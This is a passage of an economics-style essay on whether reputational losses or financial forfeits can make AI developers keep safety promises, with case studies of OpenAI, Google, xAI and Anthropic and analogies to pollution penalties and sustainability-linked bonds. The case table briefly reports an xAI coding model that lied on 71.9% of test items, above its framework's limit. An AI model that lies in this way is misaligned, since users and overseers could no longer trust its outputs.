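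A developer might expect such an end if it thought AI would soon put one company so far ahead that customers had nowhere else to go. Breaking the promise could also help it become that company. Suppose skipping the delay gives the developer a 10% chance of a lead worth $200 billion. Its expected gain rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, while its expected reputational loss falls from $12 billion to $10.8 billion because customers couldn't leave if it won. The expected loss then offsets only about a third of the expected gain.

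Competition should eventually use up the extra profit from the premium, as companies spend it on attracting customers. Klein and Leffler argue that this spending can act as a hostage if the company can't recover it after cheating. For example, a shop can't resell an expensive sign with its name on it, and earns back the cost only if customers return. Anthropic's $895 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments might have a similar effect, since the company would still owe much of the money if its customers left. But while computers are scarce, it could probably rent some out.

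### Would customers leave over a safety promise?

For reputation to work in this way, people must see the breach, they must care about it, and they must be able to leave.

Customers rarely see breaches that happen inside a company. Customers who pay by the month or per use can leave fairly easily, and Klein and Leffler find that reputation works better when customers buy often. But only a few companies sell frontier models, so a customer who wants to punish one has to find a rival with a better record and a good enough model.

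The hardest condition to meet is that customers care. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave because the company sold them a bad product. But a business that uses an AI model to write software gets the same code whether or not the developer finished testing the model for biological dangers. If the developer breaks a promise to pause, the business may even get a better model sooner.

People pay for trust when they bear the risk themselves. Klein and Leffler mention that unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. A bank might pay more for a model that won't leak its records. Such a premium gives a developer much more reason to keep promises about privacy and reliability than promises about catastrophes.

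A developer may also share its reputation with its rivals. If the public blamed AI in general for an accident, the careless developer would bear only part of the lost business, and careful developers would bear the rest. Klein and Leffler describe the same problem in markets where buyers can't tell which company made a product.

### What misconduct costs a company's reputation

Economists estimate a company's reputational loss from the fall in the total value of its shares when news of its misconduct appears. They adjust for movements in the wider market, then subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs. If investors expect customers or suppliers to leave the company, the fall should be larger than those costs.

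*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examines American companies accused of breaking environmental law and concludes that the law punishes them and that reputation adds little to the penalty. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured the change in share prices over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the report was of an allegation and by 1.58% when it announced formal charges.

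Karpoff and his co-authors had data on penalties for 148 cases. Fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and compliance or cleanup costs averaged $93.6 million. Together these legal penalties came to 2.26% of a company's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62%, so there was no additional loss to attribute to reputation. Some cases reached the press only when the company settled, and investors may already have expected those penalties. Without those cases, about 20.5% of the fall in share value could be attributed to reputation, but this figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

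The size of the fall also depended on the eventual fine or damages. It did not depend on the type of harm or on who brought the case, though one might expect it to if investors were reacting to public anger.

The sample came from a single newspaper, so it left out less newsworthy violations, and it ended before social media and before most investors paid attention to environmental records. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and repeated the study with newer cases. In those cases, share prices fell by less than in the original sample, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

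Other evidence suggests that investors do care about environmental conduct. In a study of American companies from 1980 to 2009, Flammer (2013) found that share prices rose when companies announced environmentally friendly initiatives. Investors may have expected these initiatives to win customers, but a rise in share price when a company announces a recycling programme doesn't show that the company would lose customers by abandoning it.

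Fraud is much more costly to a company's reputation:

| Misconduct | Who is harmed | Estimated part due to lost reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud against customers, suppliers or other private parties | People who deal with the company | More than 90% of the total penalty |
| False accounts | Mainly investors | 66.6% of the lost share value |
| Environmental violations | Mainly outsiders | About 20.5% of the lost share value, possibly none |

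The first figure comes from a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott. The second comes from *Cost to firms of cooking the books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which found that companies lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties.

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the environmental study, explains the difference with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they can't stop buying the company's products if they never bought any. Its customers can, but they have little reason to, because the metal they receive is as good as before. By contrast, a company that defrauds its customers loses sales, and one that cheats its suppliers has to pay more or loses credit.

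### Pollution or fraud?

If a developer breaks a promise to pause, most of the danger falls on people who have no dealings with it, much as with pollution. If the environmental figures held for a company worth $1 trillion, an allegation would cut its value by about $17 billion, including about $3.5 billion from lost reputation. If keeping the promise cost $10 billion and the forfeit had an even chance of being enforced, this reputational loss would reduce the forfeit needed from $20 billion to $13 billion. This is a generous estimate, since the true reputational loss may be zero.

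But a broken promise can also resemble fraud. The developer may have used the promise to win customers, recruits and investors, who would then have reason to doubt its other promises. In the environmental debate, the economist Mark Cohen argued that customers might doubt the quality of a company's products after learning that it had falsified documents. For this reason, a developer that concealed a failed safety test would probably lose more than one that openly revised its policy and explained why. The reputational penalty might therefore encourage developers to rewrite promises instead of breaking them secretly, which would be more honest but would not preserve the pause.

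### The race to the top

Amodei argues that the market rewards responsible developers more than most people realise, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and shares its risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people and push rivals to act as responsibly.

His best evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and when a candidate says they chose the company because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in that practice, "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one coordinates these choices,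 and he thinks people underestimate it for the same reason.

Pressure from researchers avoids the main weakness of customer pressure. Researchers may care about people outside the company, and they can often see breaches that customers can't. They also work for the developer, so they can punish it directly by resigning. If enough of them resigned to set the next model back by six weeks, the developer would gain nothing by skipping a six-week delay.

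Amodei also acknowledges that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. He says the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, its leaders either expected a reward or cared about more than money. If they cared about more than money, they would need a smaller penalty to keep their word than Klein and Leffler's managers would.

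His account is plausible, but he heads a company that benefits if people believe it, and he gives no figures for how many recruits would have gone elsewhere. It also mainly concerns the reward for adopting a good practice. Employees who joined because of a promise may stay after the company drops it, especially if protesting too loudly would lower the value of their shares.

Researchers' bargaining power may also shrink as models become able to do more of their work, because a developer then loses less when they resign. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

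### Reputation in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the idea that reputation is worth money. The company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also lists Amodei's personal reputation among the risks.

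Yet that dispute began because Anthropic refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "political backlash" over its views on safety. A developer has different reputations with different people, and by keeping a safety promise it can lose goodwill with a government that wants fewer restrictions. In the condition for keeping a promise, R is the reputational loss from breaking it minus the reputational loss from keeping it, so R could be negative.

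Shareholders could push in the same direction. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe. But Anthropic warns investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly.

Still, a risk's appearance in a prospectus is weak evidence of its size. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Mowshowitz thinks that elsewhere in the prospectus Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expected most investors to prefer a developer that would not sacrifice much for safety.

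### How a developer could stake more of its reputation

A developer can raise the reputational cost of a breach by making its promise easier to check and harder to disown. It could publish a statement like this:

> We will not sell our next model until an outside evaluator, named below, has published the results of its biological tests. This applies until 31 December 2027, whatever our competitors do. If we break this promise, I will say so publicly within a week.
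>
> Signed by the chief executive and every member of the board

The statement names the test and the evaluator, so a journalist could tell whether the company had kept its word. It also rules out the most likely excuse. Because it lasts for a limited time, the people who signed it will probably still be in charge when the company has to keep it. But once it expires, the developer loses nothing by ignoring it. The company could avoid this by publishing each new statement well before the old one expires.

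When a company's leaders sign its promise, they stake their personal reputations as well as the company's. An executive who breaks the promise and moves to another company keeps that record. New executives would have to sign when appointed, or the promise would weaken with every departure. Even so, a signature is a modest stake for someone who expects to become much richer or more powerful by breaking the promise.

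A developer could also give the people it deals with a reason to care whether it keeps its promise. Large customers could receive the right to cancel their contracts without penalty after a breach. Employees who resigned over a breach could keep shares they would normally lose by leaving. If the company advertised the promise heavily, more customers would know about it, and the company would lose the value of that advertising if it broke the promise. Klein and Leffler add that a company with many products has more to lose if customers react to a breach by avoiding all of them. In principle, Google could therefore lose a great deal, but few people are likely to stop using its search engine because of a missed safety test.

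These measures work best with an adjudicator. Many customers and employees will not study a dispute over test results, but they can understand a ruling that the developer broke its promise. A small bond could therefore increase R as well as F, because the public would learn of the breach from the formal finding needed to collect the bond. But the bond could reduce R if people treated the payment as settling the matter, so the panel should publish its reasons and state plainly that the developer broke its word.

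## What have AI developers lost by breaking or weakening promises?

Reputation can hold a developer to its word only if people punish broken promises. Developers have already broken or weakened several safety promises, so we can check whether they then lost revenue, users, staff or investors, or faced legal penalties. Most of the visible losses are small, but these companies have grown so fast that a fairly large loss could go unnoticed.

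### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train and run models.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that amount. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

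The wording of the promise gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, so safety work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%. OpenAI also didn't specify how much it would provide each year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal shares each year or most of the total in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. OpenAI could therefore still keep the promise in theory. If it now has 20 times as much computing power as in July 2023, the whole amount would be 1% of its current total. However, OpenAI refused the team's requests and then disbanded it, which suggests that it didn't intend to keep the promise.

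The clearest loss was of staff. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned the week the company disbanded it, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic.

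The broken promise does not explain all of these departures. Schulman said that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo's doubts began before the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that episode confirmed them. Investors did not seem to mind, as OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion at the start of the year.

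OpenAI may have lost much more by breaking an older promise. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew reports that as the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received the power to veto a merger with any such project. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. They had wider disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, so nobody can say how much the veto contributed to their departure. But if it contributed even slightly, this may be the broken promise that has hurt an AI developer most.

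### Late reports and missed deadlines

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to publish a report, including safety test results, with each significant new model they released to the public. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document describing a model and its tests. It published a short one about three weeks later.

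Google said that the first version was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But anyone could already use the model, so on a plain reading Google had missed its own deadline. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The dispute had no visible effect on demand. The Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million by October.

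At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025. By the deadline, Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft made up largely of placeholders, and its fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher. A week after publishing that version, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty. Many of the other frameworks were so vague that a company could hardly break them.

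Investors again showed little concern. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Rockets and satellites account for much of that value, so the valuation is weak evidence about xAI's reputation.

### Scoring the White House commitments

These cases came to light because somebody complained. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took a more systematic approach, scoring all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done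 what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, on which 11 scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.

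The study measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A company could also earn a point while acting against the spirit of a commitment. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues used only information the companies released, so complaints from former employees did not count.

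A low score has not obviously hurt any company. Apple, which came last, is the most valuable company in the world, at $5.1 trillion. But it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and few people buy a phone because of its maker's AI commitments. The White House attached no penalties to the commitments and set up no system to check whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and require companies to publish evidence of compliance.

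### Anthropic after February 2026

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause by revising its policy, as its rules allowed. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by saying the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They first reacted negatively but came to see the change more favourably.

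Many people who followed AI safety closely trusted Anthropic less afterwards. For some, this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic released some of the most capable models in the world, people heard that it had never made that commitment. thezvi now regards the company's commitments as "only statements of intent". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like", but argued that the new commitments still carried some weight.

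The loss of trust also affected how people received Anthropic's later proposals. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company and common rules across the industry. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic would revise these ideas whenever they got in its way. But Altman and Musk both responded favourably, so Anthropic's rivals were still willing to listen to it.

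The same month, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was objecting to the race to build superintelligence, and nothing suggests that the revised policy alone made him leave. Anthropic responded by citing its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development. Anthropic was still using the policy to reassure the public seven months after dropping its main promise.

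Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two and a half times the previous quarter's $4.7 billion, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The newsletter GenAI Academy reports that the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 in April, the first weeks after the revision. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but neither Mowshowitz nor Williams attributes this to a loss of trust in Anthropic's safety promises. Mowshowitz mainly blames the company's models, while Williams suggests that demand may be nearing saturation.

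Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion less than two weeks before the revision. When its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading in November, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion by ABC News' figures, or $1.3 trillion according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). By either figure, its value had more than tripled in nine months.

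Another event makes this growth hard to interpret. In the same week as the revision, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop limits on military use of its models, and even thezvi gave it credit for that. OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users organised a boycott of ChatGPT. On 28 February, Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones at about four times the previous day's rate, by the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Far more people noticed Anthropic's refusal than noticed that it had dropped a different limit in the revision. It could easily have gained more customers from the dispute than it may have lost over the revision.

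The boycott is also the best evidence that ordinary users will sometimes punish a developer over its principles. The users who joined it had a simple story to react to, a rival app that worked about as well, and a fear that the government might use AI to spy on people like them. When a developer revises a promise about hypothetical future models, users still have the rival app, but they lack the simple story and the personal fear.

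### When companies backed down

Criticism has sometimes made a developer reverse a policy. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed", Kahn reports, and within a week the company was releasing former employees from the terms. Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, so it gave up little by dropping the threat.

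Anthropic backed down over an even smaller matter in March 2025, after it removed references to the White House commitments from its website. When journalists asked about the removal, the company said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section explaining how it was meeting them.

OpenAI gave up much more in May 2025, when it dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. Former employees, charities and prominent researchers had campaigned against the plan, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could also have tried to block it. OpenAI said it changed its mind after talking to them and to civic leaders. Public anger probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much it would have achieved without the officials.

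Anthropic has both slightly strengthened and slightly weakened its policy since February. In April it added that it may consider pausing even when its remaining commitments don't require it, though it describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance see its full Risk Reports, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Neither change restored the promise to pause, and no developer is known to have restored an expensive safety promise because of criticism alone.

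Courts respond more readily to injuries and breaches of legal duty than to broken policies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had weakened ChatGPT's rules for conversations about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Elon Musk also put the company through years of litigation over its shift away from its charitable mission, but he had donated millions of dollars and owned a competitor. People who had only relied on a safety framework would find it much harder to sue.

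### The cases compared

| Promise | What the developer did | Breach or revision? | Visible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project close to human-level AI and help it (2018) | Gave Microsoft a veto | Undermined, but never put to the test | May have contributed to the departures that led to Anthropic |
| OpenAI would spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling superintelligence (2023) | Gave the main team far less, then disbanded it | Probably a breach, though the four years end in July 2027 | Senior staff resigned; valuation rose from $86 billion to $157 billion |
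| Google would publish a safety report with each significant new model (2023) | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's about three weeks late | Breach on a plain reading, which Google disputes | Letter from 60 parliamentarians; users increased |
| xAI would publish a safety framework by February 2025 (2024) | Published a draft, then a fuller version six months late | Breach in substance | Criticism |
| xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test (2025) | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | Breach, or an exception made afterwards | Criticism |
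| OpenAI would add safeguards to models with high cyber capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without all of them | Disputed | Criticism |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Removed the general promise in 2026 | Permitted revision | Lost trust among close followers; value more than tripled |

None of these cases is known to have led to a fine. California's law on safety frameworks took effect only in January 2026, after most of them.

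### Why the losses are hard to see

Anthropic's revenue grew by 147% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If it had made 1% more sales in the second quarter, growth would have been about 149%, so no outsider could have detected a reputational loss of that size. Yet permanently losing 1% of its business might cost a trillion-dollar company around $10 billion, as much as the imaginary developer gains by skipping its six-week delay. The record therefore can't rule out a reputational loss large enough to matter.

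The revision is unlikely to have caused a very large loss of sales. If it had cost Anthropic a fifth of its sales, the company would have grown by 209% in a single quarter without the revision. Anthropic probably did not have the computers to serve that many customers, since it was soon renting extra capacity at short notice. A company with more demand than it can meet can also replace customers who leave in protest with others who are waiting.

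The cases are also a biased sample, because a developer that expects to lose more than it gains by breaking a promise will keep it, and the loss it avoided never appears in the record. Suppose ten developers could each gain $1 billion by breaking a promise, but eight would each suffer a reputational loss of $2 billion and the other two a loss of $200 million each. Only those two would break their promises, so an observer who studied the broken promises would put the average loss at $200 million, when the average for all ten is $1.64 billion. The recorded losses therefore probably understate what other developers would lose.

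Some breaches never become public, so they don't harm the developer's reputation. Other losses may be delayed. Anthropic might suffer for its revision only when it next needs sceptics to believe it, for example after an accident or during negotiations over a joint pause.

Employees appear to have the most power to impose a loss on a developer. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within five days. When about 14 safety researchers left in the months around the end of the Superalignment team, the company carried on. The 2023 threat was the only time most of OpenAI's staff tried to force a change, and they were supporting the chief executive against directors who wanted to restrain him. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price.

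### How large is R?

A trillion-dollar developer probably has between nothing and a few billion dollars of reputation to lose by breaking a promise about catastrophic risk. This estimate rests on thin evidence, but it fits the pollution studies, which implied a loss of at most about $3.5 billion for a company of that size. The loss could be much larger if the developer lied about what it had done, if many employees resigned together, or if the promise protected customers.

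A reputational loss of this size replaces only part of a forfeit. If the developer gains $10 billion by breaking its promise and half of breaches lead to forfeiture, a reputational loss (R) of $1 billion reduces the forfeit needed to deter a breach from $20 billion to $18 billion.

Overestimating the reputational loss, R, is more dangerous than underestimating it. A regulator that assumed a loss of $5 billion would ask for a forfeit of only $10 billion. If the true loss was $1 billion, the developer would expect to lose $6 billion by breaking its promise and would still gain $4 billion overall. With the same true loss, a regulator that assumed no reputational loss would ask for $2 billion more than it needed. That would tie up more of the developer's money and raise the cost of a mistaken forfeit, but the developer would keep its promise.

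## Would developers promise less if breaking a promise cost money?

A forfeit that makes developers keep their promises may also make them promise less. When Anthropic announced its pause commitment in 2023, it knew it would owe nobody money for dropping it. If dropping it had cost $20 billion, the company might have promised something weaker, or nothing.

### A model of how much to promise

Suppose a developer is deciding how long it will promise to delay its next model if a test shows that the model is dangerous. A promise of two weeks earns it goodwill worth $4 billion from customers, recruits and officials. A promise of six weeks earns $7 billion, and twelve weeks earns $8 billion. The developer does not yet know what the delay will cost, because that depends on how close its rivals are at the time.

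| Position of rivals | Chance | Cost of a 2-week delay | Cost of a 6-week delay | Cost of a 12-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 40% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Close behind | 50% | $2 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Level | 10% | $20 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion |

To keep things simple, assume that every breach leads to forfeiture and that a breach does no harm to the developer's reputation. When the test shows danger, the developer either delays or pays the forfeit, F, whichever is cheaper. The value of making a promise is therefore

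goodwill − average of (cost of the delay or F, whichever is smaller)

If F is $10 billion, a six-week promise costs the developer $0.6 billion when rivals are far behind, $6 billion when they are close and $10 billion when they are level. Weighted by the chances, that averages $4.24 billion, which leaves $2.76 billion of the goodwill. A two-week promise would leave $1.92 billion and a twelve-week promise $1.52 billion, so the developer promises six weeks. The same calculation gives these results for other forfeits:

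| Forfeit | Delay the developer promises | How often it keeps the promise | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | Never | None |
| $5 billion | 12 weeks | 40% | 4.8 weeks |
| $10 billion | 6 weeks | 90% | 5.4 weeks |
| $70 billion | 2 weeks | Always | 2 weeks |

Each extra $1 billion of forfeit raises the developer's expected cost by $1 billion times the chance that it breaks the promise. A stricter promise is more likely to be broken, so raising the forfeit makes strict promises less attractive compared with weak ones.

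If every week of delay is equally valuable, a six-week promise is worth more than a twelve-week promise when the developer keeps it more than twice as often. The developer keeps its six-week promise 90% of the time under the $10 billion forfeit, but would keep a twelve-week promise only 40% of the time under the $5 billion forfeit, so the six-week promise is worth more. The $70 billion forfeit produces a perfect record, so a regulator that looked only at how often developers kept their promises would choose it, even though the public would get less than half as much delay as under the $10 billion forfeit.

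The model assumes that people reward a promise for its wording. If they instead rewarded it in proportion to how likely they thought the developer was to keep it, a promise with no forfeit would earn nothing. A six-week promise backed by $10 billion would earn 90% of $7 billion. That would still leave the developer about $2.1 billion better off than if it had promised nothing, so it would have a reason to volunteer for the forfeit. Forfeits therefore discourage strict promises most when the public has been giving developers credit for promises they would not keep.

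### Loans with a penalty for missing a climate target

Since the late 2010s, companies have put money behind environmental promises by selling sustainability-linked bonds. Unlike the bonds that coal companies post, these are loans from investors, and the company usually has to pay a higher interest rate if it misses a target it set itself. By March 2024 companies had sold 722 of them, worth $273 billion, according to *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024).

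In 2021, for example, the food company General Mills borrowed $500 million for ten years at 2.25%. It agreed to pay another 0.25 percentage points, or $1.25 million a year, if it failed to cut certain greenhouse gas emissions by 21% between 2020 and 2025. Together with a similar penalty on another loan, this would have added about 0.5% to the company's interest bill.

The targets are mostly easy to reach. Feldhütter and colleagues used each company's past figures, such as its yearly emissions, to calculate how likely it was to miss its target under various assumptions about its future progress. The average chance of a miss ranged from 14% to 39%. The highest figure assumes that companies carry on as before, so most would meet their targets without extra effort.

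A penalty this small can hardly explain why companies choose such easy targets. A simpler explanation is that investors accept interest rates 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points lower for the environmental label itself. A company that can get the label with an easy target has little reason to choose a hard one.

The target dates companies choose are better evidence that penalties weaken promises. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) examined 208 of these bonds. A company that misses its target pays the higher rate only from the target date until the bond matures, so a later date means a smaller total penalty. When the penalty was 0.25 percentage points higher, the target date was later by 11% of the bond's life.

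On a ten-year loan, that is a little over a year. A company that would pay an extra 0.25 points a year for the last 4.3 years faces a total penalty of about 1.1% of the amount borrowed. If the rate doubles to 0.5 points but applies for only the last 3.2 years, the total is 1.6%, so doubling the rate raises the penalty by only about half. The model would predict this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that high penalties cause late dates, because some companies may offer investors a high penalty to make up for a late date. Ul Haq and Doumbia also found that companies with high carbon dioxide emissions were more likely to choose late dates.

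When companies have missed their targets, they have paid, but not much:

| Borrower | Increase in interest rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public Power Corporation, a Greek utility | 0.5 points | €4 million a year |
| Enel, an Italian energy company | 0.25 points | €25 million a year |
| Accor, a French hotel group | 0.25 points | €1.75 million in each of two years |
| L&Q, a British housing association | 0.125 points | $0.5 million a year |

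S&P Global (2023) reports that the Greek utility's miss in 2022 was one of the first. Enel's penalty, the largest of the four, was only 0.44% of its interest costs. Accor missed two targets on a €700 million bond, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Air France KLM and Accor to pay bond penalties*. In Energy Connects' *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed*, L&Q blamed the cost-of-living crisis, which it said had forced "tough decisions on budgets everywhere". L&Q's penalty was half a million dollars, so missing the target may well have been cheaper than meeting it.

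A missed target can also be a good sign, because if every company hit every target, the targets would probably be too easy. In Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*, Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, welcomed Enel's miss as proof that targets can be ambitious.

A much larger test came in 2025, when more than 250 of these bonds reached a deadline, up from about 24 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025). Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* reports that the investment firm PIMCO thought most borrowers were on track. Even so, IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicts that after a string of misses, borrowers will set "more realistic ambitions". If they do, even small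 penalties and some bad publicity will have led companies to promise less.

### Smokers who staked their savings

Companies can adjust both the promise and the penalty. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested what people do when the promise is fixed and they choose only how much to stake. A bank in the Philippines offered 781 smokers a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Each customer then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the deposits of those who passed and gave the rest of the money to charity.

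Only 83 people, or 11%, accepted. About 90% of them opened their account with the minimum deposit of roughly $1, though the average balance grew to $11, about a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds failed the test and lost their money. They had made about 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed. Many of those who failed may have stopped adding money once they expected to lose it.

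The offer still helped. The researchers compared everyone who received it, including those who turned it down, with a randomly chosen group who were not offered it. In a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass, an increase of more than a third over the other group.

If developers behaved like the smokers, few would post a voluntary bond, and most of those would post as little as they could. But the smokers wanted help resisting a temptation. A developer that breaks a promise to pause may think it is doing the right thing, so it has less reason to want a stake that would stop it.

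### When legal risk makes companies go quiet

A company that can't weaken a promise enough to avoid the risk of a penalty may stop making it in public. In June 2024 Canada passed a law requiring companies to back up environmental claims about their business with evidence gathered by a recognised method, with fines that could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, had advertised a plan for net-zero emissions. It removed nearly everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law.

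The law may have stopped some misleading claims, as intended, but it also applied to careful companies, which had to consider how a court might interpret their wording. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed removing parts of the law, arguing that it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The government gave this explanation after oil companies had lobbied hard against the law.

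Silence does less harm if the company carries on with the work, but outsiders can no longer check its progress, and its rivals have no public promise to match. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do. If a heavy forfeit deterred developers from making ambitious voluntary promises, lawmakers would have fewer working examples to copy, and AI laws would be harder to write.

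### How Anthropic's wording changed

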